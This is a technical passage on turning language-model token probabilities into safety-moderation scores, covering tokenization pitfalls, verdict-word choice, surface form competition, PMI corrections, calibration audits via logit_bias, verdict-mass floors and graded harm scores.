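In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) ran an early test of this procedure on harmful text. They put a sentence in quotation marks and added a line such as "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?" and then "Answer:". The score was P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). They called this self-diagnosis because language models had written the sentences.

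The tests covered four sizes of GPT-2, a base model, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of T5, with 2.8 and 11 billion parameters. T5 isn't strictly a base model, because it learned to fill gaps in text rather than to predict the next token, but like GPT-2, these versions had no instruction training.

The sentences came from a large collection of GPT-2's output. For each of six attributes, including toxicity, threats and profanity, the researchers used Perspective API, which scores comments automatically, to pick the 10,000 sentences most likely to have the attribute and the 10,000 least likely. Perspective's scores also served as the correct labels. The researchers chose each model's threshold on 2,000 development examples.

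The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any attribute. The largest averaged 72.7% accuracy, and its scores correlated at 0.51 with Perspective's. The larger T5 reached 87.3% accuracy and a correlation of 0.74. So a large enough model can do this task with pretraining alone, and the largest model in the test is small by today's standards.

The test was easier than moderation, though, because taking the 10,000 highest and lowest scores leaves out most borderline sentences, which are the ones moderators find hard. The labels also came from an automated system, Perspective, whose toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings on a small sample. That is about the same as the largest GPT-2's correlation with Perspective (0.64). And because the thresholds were set using labelled examples, the accuracy figures are little help in judging whether a raw probability of 0.7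 meant anything.

The researchers also found that replacing "Yes" and "No" with "yes" and "no" or with "true" and "false" made little difference. Removing the quotation marks hurt performance slightly, but removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" hurt it badly for almost every model. This surprised them, but it makes sense if those words turn the prompt into a document where an answer comes next. When they asked about "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models did no better than chance, so a short definition belongs in the prompt.

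### Spaces, line breaks and capitals

A tokenizer usually treats a word with a space in front of it as a different token from the word alone. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D", with the space, is token 423. Ordinary text such as "Answer: D" contains token 423. If the prompt ends with a space after the colon, that space becomes its own token and the model has to continue with token 35, a sequence that is rare in normal text.

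*Mind the Gap* found that all 15 models it tested were more accurate on MMLU when the space was part of the answer token, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points. Calibration error fell in 12 of the 15 models. It fell from 0.074 to 0.017 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and from 0.026 to 0.005 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Listing the options before the question raised the Llama model's error from 0.005 to 0.027, so calibration depends on the prompt as well as the model.

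The rule isn't universal, because tokenizers differ. Llama 3.1 splits " 1" into a space and a digit, so the choice makes no difference for numbered options. A reliable check is to tokenize the document with and without the verdict. The longer list of tokens should begin with the entire shorter list, and the remaining tokens are the verdict. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes a similar precaution for diffusion models. Its tokenizers store " yes" and " no" as single tokens but split both words when the leading space is missing, so the program checks on loading that each answer is a single token and stops with an error if either isn't.

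Line breaks cause the same trouble. The instructions for Meta's Llama Guard family of guard models, given in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, require the first line of the output to read "safe" or "unsafe". But Llama Guard 3 writes two line breaks before the verdict, so code that reads the first token gets the probability of white space. *Tutorial*, a post by LuisVasquezBSC on the model's forum, solves this by adding the two line breaks to the prompt. The next token is then the verdict, and the code can read the probability of "unsafe" even when the model would have written "safe".

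Errors of this kind rarely produce a warning. In *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, forum user ctdfuji asked for working code. One reply printed the model's output, in which "unsafe" is token 39257 and "safe" is 19193. The snippet in a later reply swaps two digits and reads token 39527 for "unsafe", so it returns the probability of some other token without raising an error. Copying the correct number into a moderation log would also be a mistake, because it is the token for "unsafe" without a leading space. Code should look up the token ID from the exact text.

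A word that is a single token in lower case can split into several tokens in capitals. According to *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), Llama-family tokenizers split "SUPPORTS" into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and "REFUTES" into "REF" and "UTES". Lower-case verdict words are therefore the safer default, unless there is a reason to use capitals in the document.

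### Verdicts of several tokens

Some tokenizers may cut "unsafe" into "un" and "safe". The word's probability is then the product of two probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum:

ln P(unsafe) = ln P(un) + ln P(safe | un),

where the last term is the probability of "safe" once "un" is already in place. To get it, one adds the verdict to the document, runs the model over the whole text and reads the probability of each verdict token given everything before it.

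Suppose P(un) is 0.30 in the shed example and P(safe | un) is 0.40. The product is 0.12, as before, and with P(safe) at 0.28 the score is still −0.85. Comparing only the first tokens gives ln 0.30 − ln 0.28 = +0.07, which wrongly suggests that "unsafe" is slightly more likely. The extra 0.18 belongs to words such as "unclear" and "unverified". This error varies from item to item and is probably largest for ambiguous messages, so subtracting a constant can't remove it. *Stability Regimes* reports that, in rare cases, the most likely first token belonged to a different label from the most likely full label.

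The shortcut is often harmless once the document contains labelled cases. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) studied a LLaMA model that splits "subjective" into "subject" and "ive". Once the label had appeared in the prompt, the model gave "ive" a probability of 0.9998 whenever "subject" came before it. The labels must still start with different tokens, as *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) points out. If a tokenizer split "harmful" and "harmless" after "harm", both labels would have the same first token, so it could not distinguish them.

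A verdict can also have several spellings, such as "yes", "Yes" and " Yes", and adding up their probabilities gives a more complete total, but it can be hard to decide which tokens to include. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, *Auditing the Judge* found 765 tokens that matched "NO" under a naive rule that checks only how a token begins, including " not" and " November", though switching to exact matching changed the AUROC by about 0.001 at most. *Granite Guardian* (2024), on IBM's guard model, describes adding up every likely token that contains "yes" or "no", ignoring capitals. A rule like that would not work for "safe" and "unsafe", because "unsafe" contains "safe" and would count toward both verdicts. *Context Over Content* (2026) faced the same overlap in written verdicts, so its program looks for "UNSAFE" first.

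*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) uses a stricter method. It multiplies token probabilities to get the probability of each exact spelling, and checks that no spelling is the beginning of another, so that nothing is counted twice. Its outcome words are "heads" and "tails", and it avoids fragments such as "HEAD", which can also begin "HEADLINES". Listing spellings doesn't solve the larger problem of synonyms, such as "harmful" for "unsafe".

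### Choosing the verdict words

"Safe" and "unsafe" suit a log because its keeper would naturally write them. But other words for the same verdict compete with them, and "unsafe" is more likely than a short common word to need several tokens. "Yes" and "no" are very common, have fewer competing words, and allow the question to name the exact rule at issue. Lettered options have the fewest competitors, and in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) every main tokenizer stored each letter from A to J as one token. However, the document has to define the letters, and a model may favour one letter regardless of what it stands for.

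This can seriously distort safety verdicts. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu gave instruction-tuned models items from several safety benchmarks, with option A to flag the item and option B to leave it alone, and compared the probabilities of the two letters. Hu then swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks. In four of the twelve combinations, the model went from mostly making one kind of mistake to mostly making the other. OLMo 2 7B, judging descriptions of moral and immoral actions, originally missed 80% of the immoral ones and wrongly flagged 3% of the moral ones. After the swap, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. Llama 3.1 8B's false-positive rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous dropped from 97% to 33%. Hu didn't test base models, but nothing suggests that they are immune, so anyone using letters should run both letter assignments.

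Yes/no questions need a similar test, because a model may lean towards "yes" whatever the question is. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are 1.9 for "Is this message unsafe?" and 0.7 for "Is this message safe?". The model has said yes to both. Let e be the evidence that the message is unsafe and b the lean towards "yes", both in log-odds. Then

b + e = 1.9 and b − e = 0.7,

which gives b = 1.3 and e = 0.6. Most of the first answer was the lean, and 0.6 is the better verdict score. The calculation assumes that the lean is equally strong in both questions and that the model treats "safe" and "unsafe" as exact opposites, so it is only approximate. Removing b can improve the ranking only if b varies between items, and it takes a second forward pass. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* applies the same idea to its coin by swapping which side stands for the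 harmless outcome.

The rest of the prompt's wording also matters. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) scored images and image-text pairs with seven vision-language models, using 15 versions of the prompt that kept the task and labels the same. For a typical item, the probability of "unsafe" varied across the versions with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. With a middling prompt, every model had a worse negative log-likelihood on both benchmarks than a constant probability of 0.5.

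The average of the 15 probabilities had a better negative log-likelihood than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging just three prompts typically gave 60% of the full improvement over a middling prompt. The models tested weren't text-only base models, but the result supports averaging verdict scores over a few versions of the document when there are no labelled cases for picking the best one.

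### Scoring categories of harm

A moderation team may also want to know which rule an item breaks. When Llama Guard flags an item, it outputs "unsafe" and a list of category codes, such as S1 for violent crimes and S9 for indiscriminate weapons. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) compares three ways of turning token probabilities into a score for each category.

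Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.8. After "unsafe", the first code is S1 with probability 0.7 and S9 with probability 0.2, and after S1 the model adds S9 with probability 0.5. The output is "unsafe", S1, S9. The conditional probability of S9 is 0.5, its probability at the point where it appears. The joint probability is the product of the probabilities up to and including that point, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. Only the marginal probability measures how likely the model is to name S9 at all. It is the total probability of all outputs that contain S9, including those that list it first, which gives 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.44.

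There are too many possible outputs to add them all up, so Praharaj and Kasundra explored only the more likely continuations at each step and dropped any path whose probability fell below one in ten million. They tested the three scores on 2,300 synthetic texts and on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The table gives the AUROC averaged over categories.

| Model | Test set | Conditional | Joint | Marginal |
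|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | synthetic | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | synthetic | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | synthetic | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | BeaverTails | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.809 |

The marginal score ranks best in every row. One likely reason is that the other two take their probabilities from codes in the written output, so they don't account for a category that the model nearly named. The gains in F1 were smaller. For Llama Guard 3, F1 rose from 0.701 to 0.768 on the synthetic texts and from 0.418 to 0.449 on BeaverTails.

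Every synthetic text broke at least two rules by design, so the synthetic half of the test shows whether a score finds the right category, not whether it separates harmful texts from harmless ones. The study also didn't measure calibration. Exploring many paths is slow, which the researchers name as an obstacle to real-time use.

It is simpler to ask a base model a separate yes/no question about each category, as Schick and colleagues did with their six attributes. When the verdict is a single token in a fixed place, its conditional, joint and marginal probabilities are equal. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) gives another reason to avoid lists. It found that models put very high probability on one label at a time and move on to a second only after writing the first, so the probabilities at any one step don't reflect their confidence in each label.

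### When the interface hides probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Commercial interfaces often return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and some return none. Hu could read the option probabilities of gpt-4.1-mini but had only verdicts and stated confidence from gpt-5.4-mini.

A short list of the most likely tokens can leave out a verdict word. *Cherry-pick Override* reports 57 cases in which the judge did not choose the verdict "conflicting" although its instructions allowed it, and the word was not among the twenty most likely tokens in any of them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* rescales the probabilities of the answer letters that appear in the list so that they sum to 1. If only one letter appears, its rescaled probability is 1, however uncertain the model was.

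A missing word's probability can't exceed that of the last token on the list. If "safe" has probability 0.90 and the twentieth token has 0.0005, the verdict score is at most ln 0.0005 − ln 0.90 = −7.5, and the item is clearly at the harmless end. If "safe" has 0.30 and the twentieth token has 0.01, which is more typical of a base model that spreads its probability widely, the score's upper limit is only −3.4. Many harmless items will then share an imprecise low score. This matters little for a filter whose threshold is far above them, but items where "safe" is the missing word are more often near the threshold. If both words are missing, there is no score. Missing words are a bigger problem when a score compares whole lists of words. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) says that the usual short token lists aren't enough for its comparison of compliant and refusing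 words.

Some interfaces that hide probabilities still offer a setting called logit_bias, which adds a chosen number to a token's logit. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) use it to test calibration in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. To find out whether the rescaled probability of "unsafe" is at least t, one adds −ln(t / (1 − t)) to the logit of "unsafe" and has the model output its most likely token. For t = 0.9 the addition is −2.20, so the model outputs "unsafe" only if that token's original logit was at least 2.20 higher than the logit of "safe". Each call shows whether the hidden probability reaches t, so a filter can apply any threshold without seeing the probability itself.

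To audit calibration, the researchers divide the labelled items into groups and test each group at a different threshold. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items in one group score at least 0.6, and 240 of those 300 are unsafe. In another group of 1,000, 200 items score at least 0.7, and 190 of those are unsafe. If the groups are alike, about 100 items per thousand score between 0.6 and 0.7, and about 50 of them are unsafe. If the scores were calibrated, about 65 would be unsafe, so the scores in this range are too high.

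Plaud and colleagues tried this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using yes/no reading questions and MMLU. They hid the probabilities from the method and kept them for comparison. An older technique, which finds each hidden score by repeated queries, needed four or five calls per item to match the accuracy of this one-call estimate. In theory, the one-call estimate's squared error shrinks with the number of items N roughly as N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−2/3) when the probabilities are visible, so a precise audit needs many more labelled items.

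The method assumes that the model will write one of the two verdict words, but a base model often won't. Adding the same large number to both words' logits forces the model to write one of them without changing the difference between the logits. The verdict mass, which is the total probability of the two words before this adjustment, remains hidden, so the audit can't detect a prompt after which a verdict was unlikely.

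## Measuring the probability that falls on other words

In the shed example, "unsafe" had a probability of 0.12 and "safe" 0.28, which left 0.60 on other words. Some of that 0.60 may be on synonyms of "unsafe" or "safe". If so, the score leaves out some of the probability the model gave to those verdicts, and may leave out more for one verdict than for the other.

Rescaling the probabilities of the verdict words so that they sum to one hides how much probability fell on other words. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives error bounds for safety judges and applies them to rescaled probabilities, so the bounds do not account for the probability on other words.

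### One meaning, several words

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gave the problem its name. Its main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. A human wants to submerge himself in water, and the model must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. People choose the whirlpool bath, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible answer, and a lot of it goes to "bathtub", which is correct but isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so it can score below "puddle" even if the model gives baths far more probability than puddles in total.

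*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) has a smaller example with made-up numbers. When asked who barks, a model gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. If the options are "dog" and "cat", it picks "cat", although "dog" and "puppy" together have a probability of 0.6.

In a moderation log, "harmful", "dangerous" and "not safe" draw probability from "unsafe", while "fine", "OK" and "harmless" draw it from "safe". Let U be the total probability of an unsafe verdict in any wording, and S the same for a safe verdict. Let a be the share of U that falls on the word "unsafe", and b the share of S that falls on "safe". Then

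verdict score = ln(U / S) + ln(a / b).

The first term is what we want to measure, and the second is the bias from surface form competition. Suppose the word "unsafe" gets 40% of the probability on all words that express an unsafe verdict, while "safe" gets 80% of the probability on all words that express a safe one, because unsafe verdicts have more common synonyms. The bias is then ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69, and an item on which the model is evenly divided gets a rescaled probability of "unsafe" of 0.33 instead of 0.50.

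A different threshold would correct for this bias if a and b were the same for every item, but they probably aren't. A moderator might well write "threat" after a threat and "illegal" after a question about buying drugs, so a would be lower for those messages than for harmful messages with no obvious label. The threats and drug questions would then score lower than other equally harmful messages, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

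### How far the missing probability can move a verdict

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much damage this competition can do. The exact amount is hard to measure, because nobody has a full list of synonyms, but the verdict mass M limits it. For two verdict words,

competition = (U − P(unsafe)) + (S − P(safe)), and

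0 ≤ competition ≤ 1 − M.

The upper limit holds because U and S can't add up to more than 1. The true figure is usually lower, since the leftover probability also covers line breaks, "needs review" and other text that gives neither verdict.

Competition can't change the model's top answer if

1 − M < P(top answer) − P(second answer).

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for other words. Even if all of that 0.10 were on synonyms for "puddle", the total for "puddle" would only reach 0.45. With just two verdicts, M = P(top) + P(second), and the condition reduces to P(top) > 0.5. The top verdict is therefore secure when its word has more than half of the model's total probability.

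The same reasoning applies to any threshold. In the shed example, U ranges from 0.12, if the leftover 0.60 is all on synonyms for "safe", to 0.72, if it is all on synonyms for "unsafe". Rescaling gives 0.30, which amounts to assuming that the leftover splits between the two sides in the same proportion as the two words. The limits stay at 0.12 and 0.72 if some of the leftover belongs to neither side and we rescale what remains. In log-odds, the reading is −0.85, but U could be anywhere from −1.99 to 0.94.

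Whether this matters depends on the threshold. A filter that flags items above 0.8 would let the shed message through anywhere in that range, and one that flags above 0.1 would flag it. At 0.5 the decision is open. For a threshold t on the probability scale,

- a flag is secure if P(unsafe) > t;
- a pass is secure if P(safe) > 1 − t.

Both conditions use the raw probabilities, before rescaling. Under them, low verdict mass is less of a problem for a filter that flags only extreme cases. With t = 0.9, a pass is secure if "safe" has a probability above 0.10, even if most of the probability is elsewhere. A flag is secure only if "unsafe" has a probability above 0.90, which a base model may rarely give.

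### Naming the options and adding labelled cases

The obvious way to raise the verdict mass is to tell the model which words to use. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a prompt containing only the question with one that also listed the answers as lettered options, for which they read the probabilities of the letters. The table gives their MMLU results with one solved example in the prompt. Random guessing would score 25%.

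| Model | Type | Mass, question only | Mass, lettered options | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, lettered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | base | 2.6% | 98.5% | 34.2% | 26.4% |
| OPT 30B | base | 2.5% | 97.9% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 davinci | base | 4.4% | 98.7% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | instruction-tuned | 3.4% | 99.4% | 34.2% | 54.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | instruction-tuned | 4.9% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 65.3% |

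Lettered options raised the mass to nearly 100% in every model, but accuracy fell almost to chance in two of the three base models. On CommonsenseQA, all three base models lost accuracy, with davinci dropping from 63.5% to 48.3%. The base models could predict that a letter came next but not which letter, so a verdict mass near 1 is not evidence that the verdict is correct.

Another of their tests, on MMLU, separates the two effects. Showing the models the answer options without the question raised the average mass from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised the mass by only 3 more percentage points, but raised accuracy by 12. So mass depends mostly on whether the model recognizes the format, and accuracy on whether it can use the content.

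Solved examples had a large effect on mass when they showed the options. Without examples, davinci met the condition for a secure top answer on 1.1% of the lettered MMLU questions. One example raised this to 88%, and eight raised it to 98%. With the question-only prompt, eight examples raised it to only 4.6%, but this result probably understates how much examples would help with safety verdicts. Each exam question has its own answers, so an example can't show the model the exact words to use next time, whereas every entry in a moderation log uses the same two verdict words. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that examples may help more when all items share the same answers, but they didn't test this.

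The models in this study are now old, and its finding about letters doesn't hold for stronger, newer models. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the eight weakest models scored close to chance with lettered options. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% with letters and 69.0% when it scored each answer's text without seeing the alternatives. The researchers also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training, and it began to learn the lettered format after about 400 billion tokens. Base models can therefore learn to use lettered options through scale and training, without instruction tuning.

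*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) updates this with 26 base models of 2 billion parameters and three of 7 to 9 billion, including OLMo 3 and Apertus. The researchers compared pairs of test set-ups that differed in one choice to see which gave more informative scores, meaning scores that rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Lettered options gave the more informative scores in 20% of their comparisons for the small models and 38% for the larger ones. Scoring the answer text without showing the options did so in 76% and 61%. These percentages describe how useful a test is to a model's developer and don't directly measure accuracy. The researchers call the differences between sizes suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

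They also tried a format that lists the options but has the model write out the full answer. Only the Norwegian tasks offered this format, and it did best there in the larger models. A moderation form with the instruction "Answer safe or unsafe", scored on those two words, has the same structure, so it is a better starting point than letters for a base model of modest size, though it uses a few extra tokens.

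Labelled examples take more work and compute, because somebody has to label them and the model has to process them in every forward pass. They are still worth including, because five examples beat none in 70% of comparisons in the small models, and the advantage held in the larger ones.

Even an explicit instruction doesn't guarantee a high probability mass on the verdict words. Weng and colleagues told seven instruction-tuned vision-language models to begin their answers with U for unsafe or S for safe. The average mass on these two letters was above 0.99 for the three Qwen models. On the two benchmarks, it was only 0.68 and 0.73 for MiniCPM-V, and 0.86 and 0.59 for Llama 3.2 11B. None of these is a base model, and a base model is less likely to follow the instruction.

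### Adding up synonyms

The most direct remedy is to count synonyms. Suppose the leftover 0.60 in the shed example includes 0.05 on "harmful", 0.03 on "dangerous", 0.17 on "fine" and 0.10 on "OK". Adding the first two to "unsafe" and the last two to "safe" gives 0.20 for unsafe and 0.55 for safe. The verdict mass rises from 0.40 to 0.75, the score changes from −0.85 to ln(0.20 / 0.55) = −1.01, and the range for U narrows from 0.12–0.72 to 0.20–0.45. Because P(safe) is now above 0.5, the example passes at a threshold of 0.5 however the remaining 0.25 is divided.

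Measuring the probability of synonyms needs no extra forward pass as long as each synonym is one token, since the model has already computed the probability of every token. But Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the true total requires a list of every synonym, which is rarely possible with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. *SelfGrader* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks, calls an adequate list of harmful and benign tokens infeasible and reads digits instead.

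An incomplete list of synonyms is still useful, because every unambiguous synonym narrows the range and the verdict mass shows how much is still missing. Synonyms are easy to find by running the prompt on a few hundred unlabelled messages, printing the most likely next words and sorting them by hand. Ambiguous words such as "sensitive" or "borderline" should stay off both lists, as should "not", which can begin "not safe" or "not a problem". Assigning the probability of "not" takes a second pass to see what follows, as with any verdict that the tokenizer splits.

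An easier alternative is to design the prompt well and test for problems. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) keeps the format consistent, puts the leading space in the answer token and repeats its tests with several response formats, but makes no numerical correction for competition. To test a safety filter with different response formats, one could score the same messages once with "safe" and "unsafe" and once with "yes" and "no". If the two rankings differ a lot, competition could be the cause, but so could the wording of the question.

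### Domain-conditional PMI

Holtzman and colleagues propose a correction that needs no list of synonyms. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more likely one thing becomes once another is known. Their version compares an answer's probability after the full question with its probability after a short piece of text that only sets the scene:

PMI(x, y) = ln P(y | x) − ln P(y | d),

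where x is the full prompt, y the answer and d the short text, called the domain premise. For CommonsenseQA, d is "? the answer is:". Suppose the bath question gives "puddle" a probability of 0.002 and "whirlpool bath" 0.0004, while the short text alone gives them 0.0001 and 0.000001. The question has made "puddle" 20 times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 400 times as likely, so PMI chooses the bath.

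The table shows some of the results for the largest GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, without solved examples.

| Test | Answers | Accuracy, highest probability | Accuracy, PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | new for each question | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | new for each question | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | new for each question | 57.6% | 53.5% |
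| ARC-Easy (school science) | new for each question | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| TREC (types of question) | fixed labels | 47.2% | 58.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | fixed labels | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | fixed labels | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| AG News (topics) | fixed labels | 75.4% | 74.7% |

PMI does better on most of these tests, and by a wide margin on OpenBookQA, but it loses ten points on ARC-Easy. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that many correct answers there are stock phrases, which are likely whatever the question is. PMI lowers the scores of answers that are likely even without the question, which reduces accuracy when common answers tend to be right.

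"Surface Form Competition: Why the Highest Probability Answer Isn't Always Right" attributes PMI's gains to removing surface form competition, but the paper's test of this is less convincing than it suggests. The test rewrites COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions, so that the model scores one fixed sentence after two different openings. Both options then end in the same words, so synonyms can't compete. If competition had been holding the models back, plain scoring should have improved, but it did so in four of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The largest GPT-3's accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 83.6%, while PMI on the original questions reached 89.2%. The rewriting also made some sentences less natural, which may have hidden a real improvement, but PMI seems to do more than remove competition.

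Wiegreffe and colleagues raise a related theoretical objection, that there is no general reason why PMI should choose the same answer as a full count of synonyms. PMI also creates a new kind of competition, because an answer that fits many questions gets a lower score on each of them. In their experiments, PMI always helped when the prompt left out the answer options but often hurt when the prompt included them. With lettered options and one example, it lowered davinci's accuracy on MMLU from 41.2% to 28.8%. Part of that loss may come from a poorly matched baseline, because they computed PMI's second term from the prompt's last line alone, without the options or the example.

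Later tests limit PMI's use further. Gu and colleagues compared it with no correction and with two corrections for answer length. PMI was best for all 15 base models on OpenBookQA, for none on ARC-Easy, and for only one on BoolQ, whose answers are "yes" and "no". They recommend no correction for BoolQ because a model should be able to produce such common words without help, especially after five examples that use them. PMI is still used for tests with unusual answers. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, but not to ARC-Easy. But in Qian and colleagues' experiments, PMI won 66% of comparisons of how clearly scores exceeded chance in the small models and only 17% in the larger ones.

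"Safe" and "unsafe" are much more like "yes" and "no" than like "whirlpool bath". With two fixed verdict words, PMI's second term is the same for every message, so PMI amounts to dividing each word's probability by a fixed prior. This needs one extra forward pass for each version of the prompt, but it can't correct a bias that varies between messages.

*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* avoids the competition by scoring the question given each answer. A safety version would compare the probability of the whole message after "The next message is unsafe:" with its probability after "The next message is safe:". Both probabilities are for the same text, so synonyms for the verdict don't matter. However, this takes two passes through every message, and a difference summed over hundreds of tokens could easily depend more on style than on harm. The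 method would need its own test on labelled messages.

### When to discard a reading

A very low verdict mass often means something is broken. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, report the average mass for every run of their two guard models and treat a value well below 1 as a format error. They adopted this check after they read the probabilities at the wrong position and got a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. That standard is too strict for a base model, which will always give some probability to other words. Laubrock's floor of 30% for the authorship test is more realistic, but it applied to whole experimental conditions, not single texts.

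There is some evidence against discarding single items too freely because of low verdict mass. Weng and colleagues sorted their inputs by how much the verdict mass varied over 15 versions of the prompt. The tenth with the most variation had more mistakes than the tenth with the least in only 7 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, as expected by chance. When they sorted by variation in the rescaled score, the most variable tenth had more mistakes in all 14. The models with the highest mass also did not always have the highest AUROC. On one benchmark, the largest Qwen model had an average mass of 0.999 and an AUROC of 0.67 after averaging over prompts, while MiniCPM-V had a mass of 0.73 and an AUROC of 0.72. This evidence is more about unstable mass than low mass, and the models were instruction-tuned, but it suggests that many low-mass readings are still usable.

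The two conditions for a secure decision give a floor that depends on the threshold. If the verdict mass is below both t and 1 − t, neither word can have enough probability to secure a flag or a pass, and the leftover could push the decision either way. That leads to the following rule:

1. Check the average mass on a few hundred unlabelled messages. If it is low, print the most likely other words. White space points to a wrong reading position, and synonyms belong on the lists.
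2. Keep any reading where P(unsafe) > t or P(safe) > 1 − t, counting the listed synonyms.
3. Discard any reading whose verdict mass is below the smaller of t and 1 − t. At a threshold of 0.5 the floor is 0.5, and at 0.8 it is 0.2.
4. Score the remaining items again with another version of the document, and use the average.

The floor assumes that t refers to the model's probability of an unsafe verdict in any wording. If a team has set its threshold on labelled cases with the same prompt, that threshold already accounts for the average probability that falls on other words. The team can instead choose the floor from data, by comparing the AUROC of low-mass and high-mass items and discarding items only at mass levels where the scores no longer reliably rank unsafe items above safe ones.

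A discarded reading must never count as "safe". A refusal can take the place of a verdict, so the items with the lowest mass may include some of the most harmful. Discarded items should go to a human reviewer or a second classifier, and any published error rate should be accompanied by a count of them. The shed message has a mass of 0.40 when only the two verdict words are counted, so a threshold of 0.5 would discard its reading. Adding the four synonyms can raise its mass enough to pass the threshold.

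## Reading a 1-to-10 grade as a distribution

A moderator may mark both a question about picking a lock and one about making nerve gas as "unsafe", although the second is far worse. A grade can record that difference. For a grade, the document ends with "Harm, 1 to 10:" instead of "Verdict:", and the verdict tokens are the numbers. One forward pass gives a probability for every grade, and a filter must combine these into a single score.

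The first step is to divide each grade's probability by the verdict mass, so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. The formula in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) omits this step. GPT-4o grades chatbot answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and the score is the sum of each number times its probability. A probability of 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" gives 34, but if the numbers had only half of the total probability (30% and 20%), the sum would be 17. On a harm scale, this error makes an item look safer than it is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) divides by the total and excludes answers for which the numbers and a special refusal token have a combined probability below 0.25.

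### Mode, median, mean and the chance of a high grade

Suppose that a message gets these probabilities after the division:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The mode is the most likely grade, here 1. The median is the grade at which the running total of the probabilities reaches one half, here 2, because 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. The mean is the sum of each grade times its probability, 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + … + 0.03 × 10 = 3.56. The chance of a grade of 7 or more is 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.25.

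Each of these is the best answer under a different measure of error, as Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, set out. The mode has the best chance of being exactly right, the median minimises the average absolute error, and the mean minimises the average squared error. If a reviewer's grade really followed the probabilities above, the three guesses would do as follows:

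| Guess | Chance of being exactly right | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 1 | 0.35 | 2.56 | 14.94 |
| Median, 2 | 0.20 | 2.26 | 10.82 |
| Mean, 3.56 | 0 | 2.53 | 8.39 |

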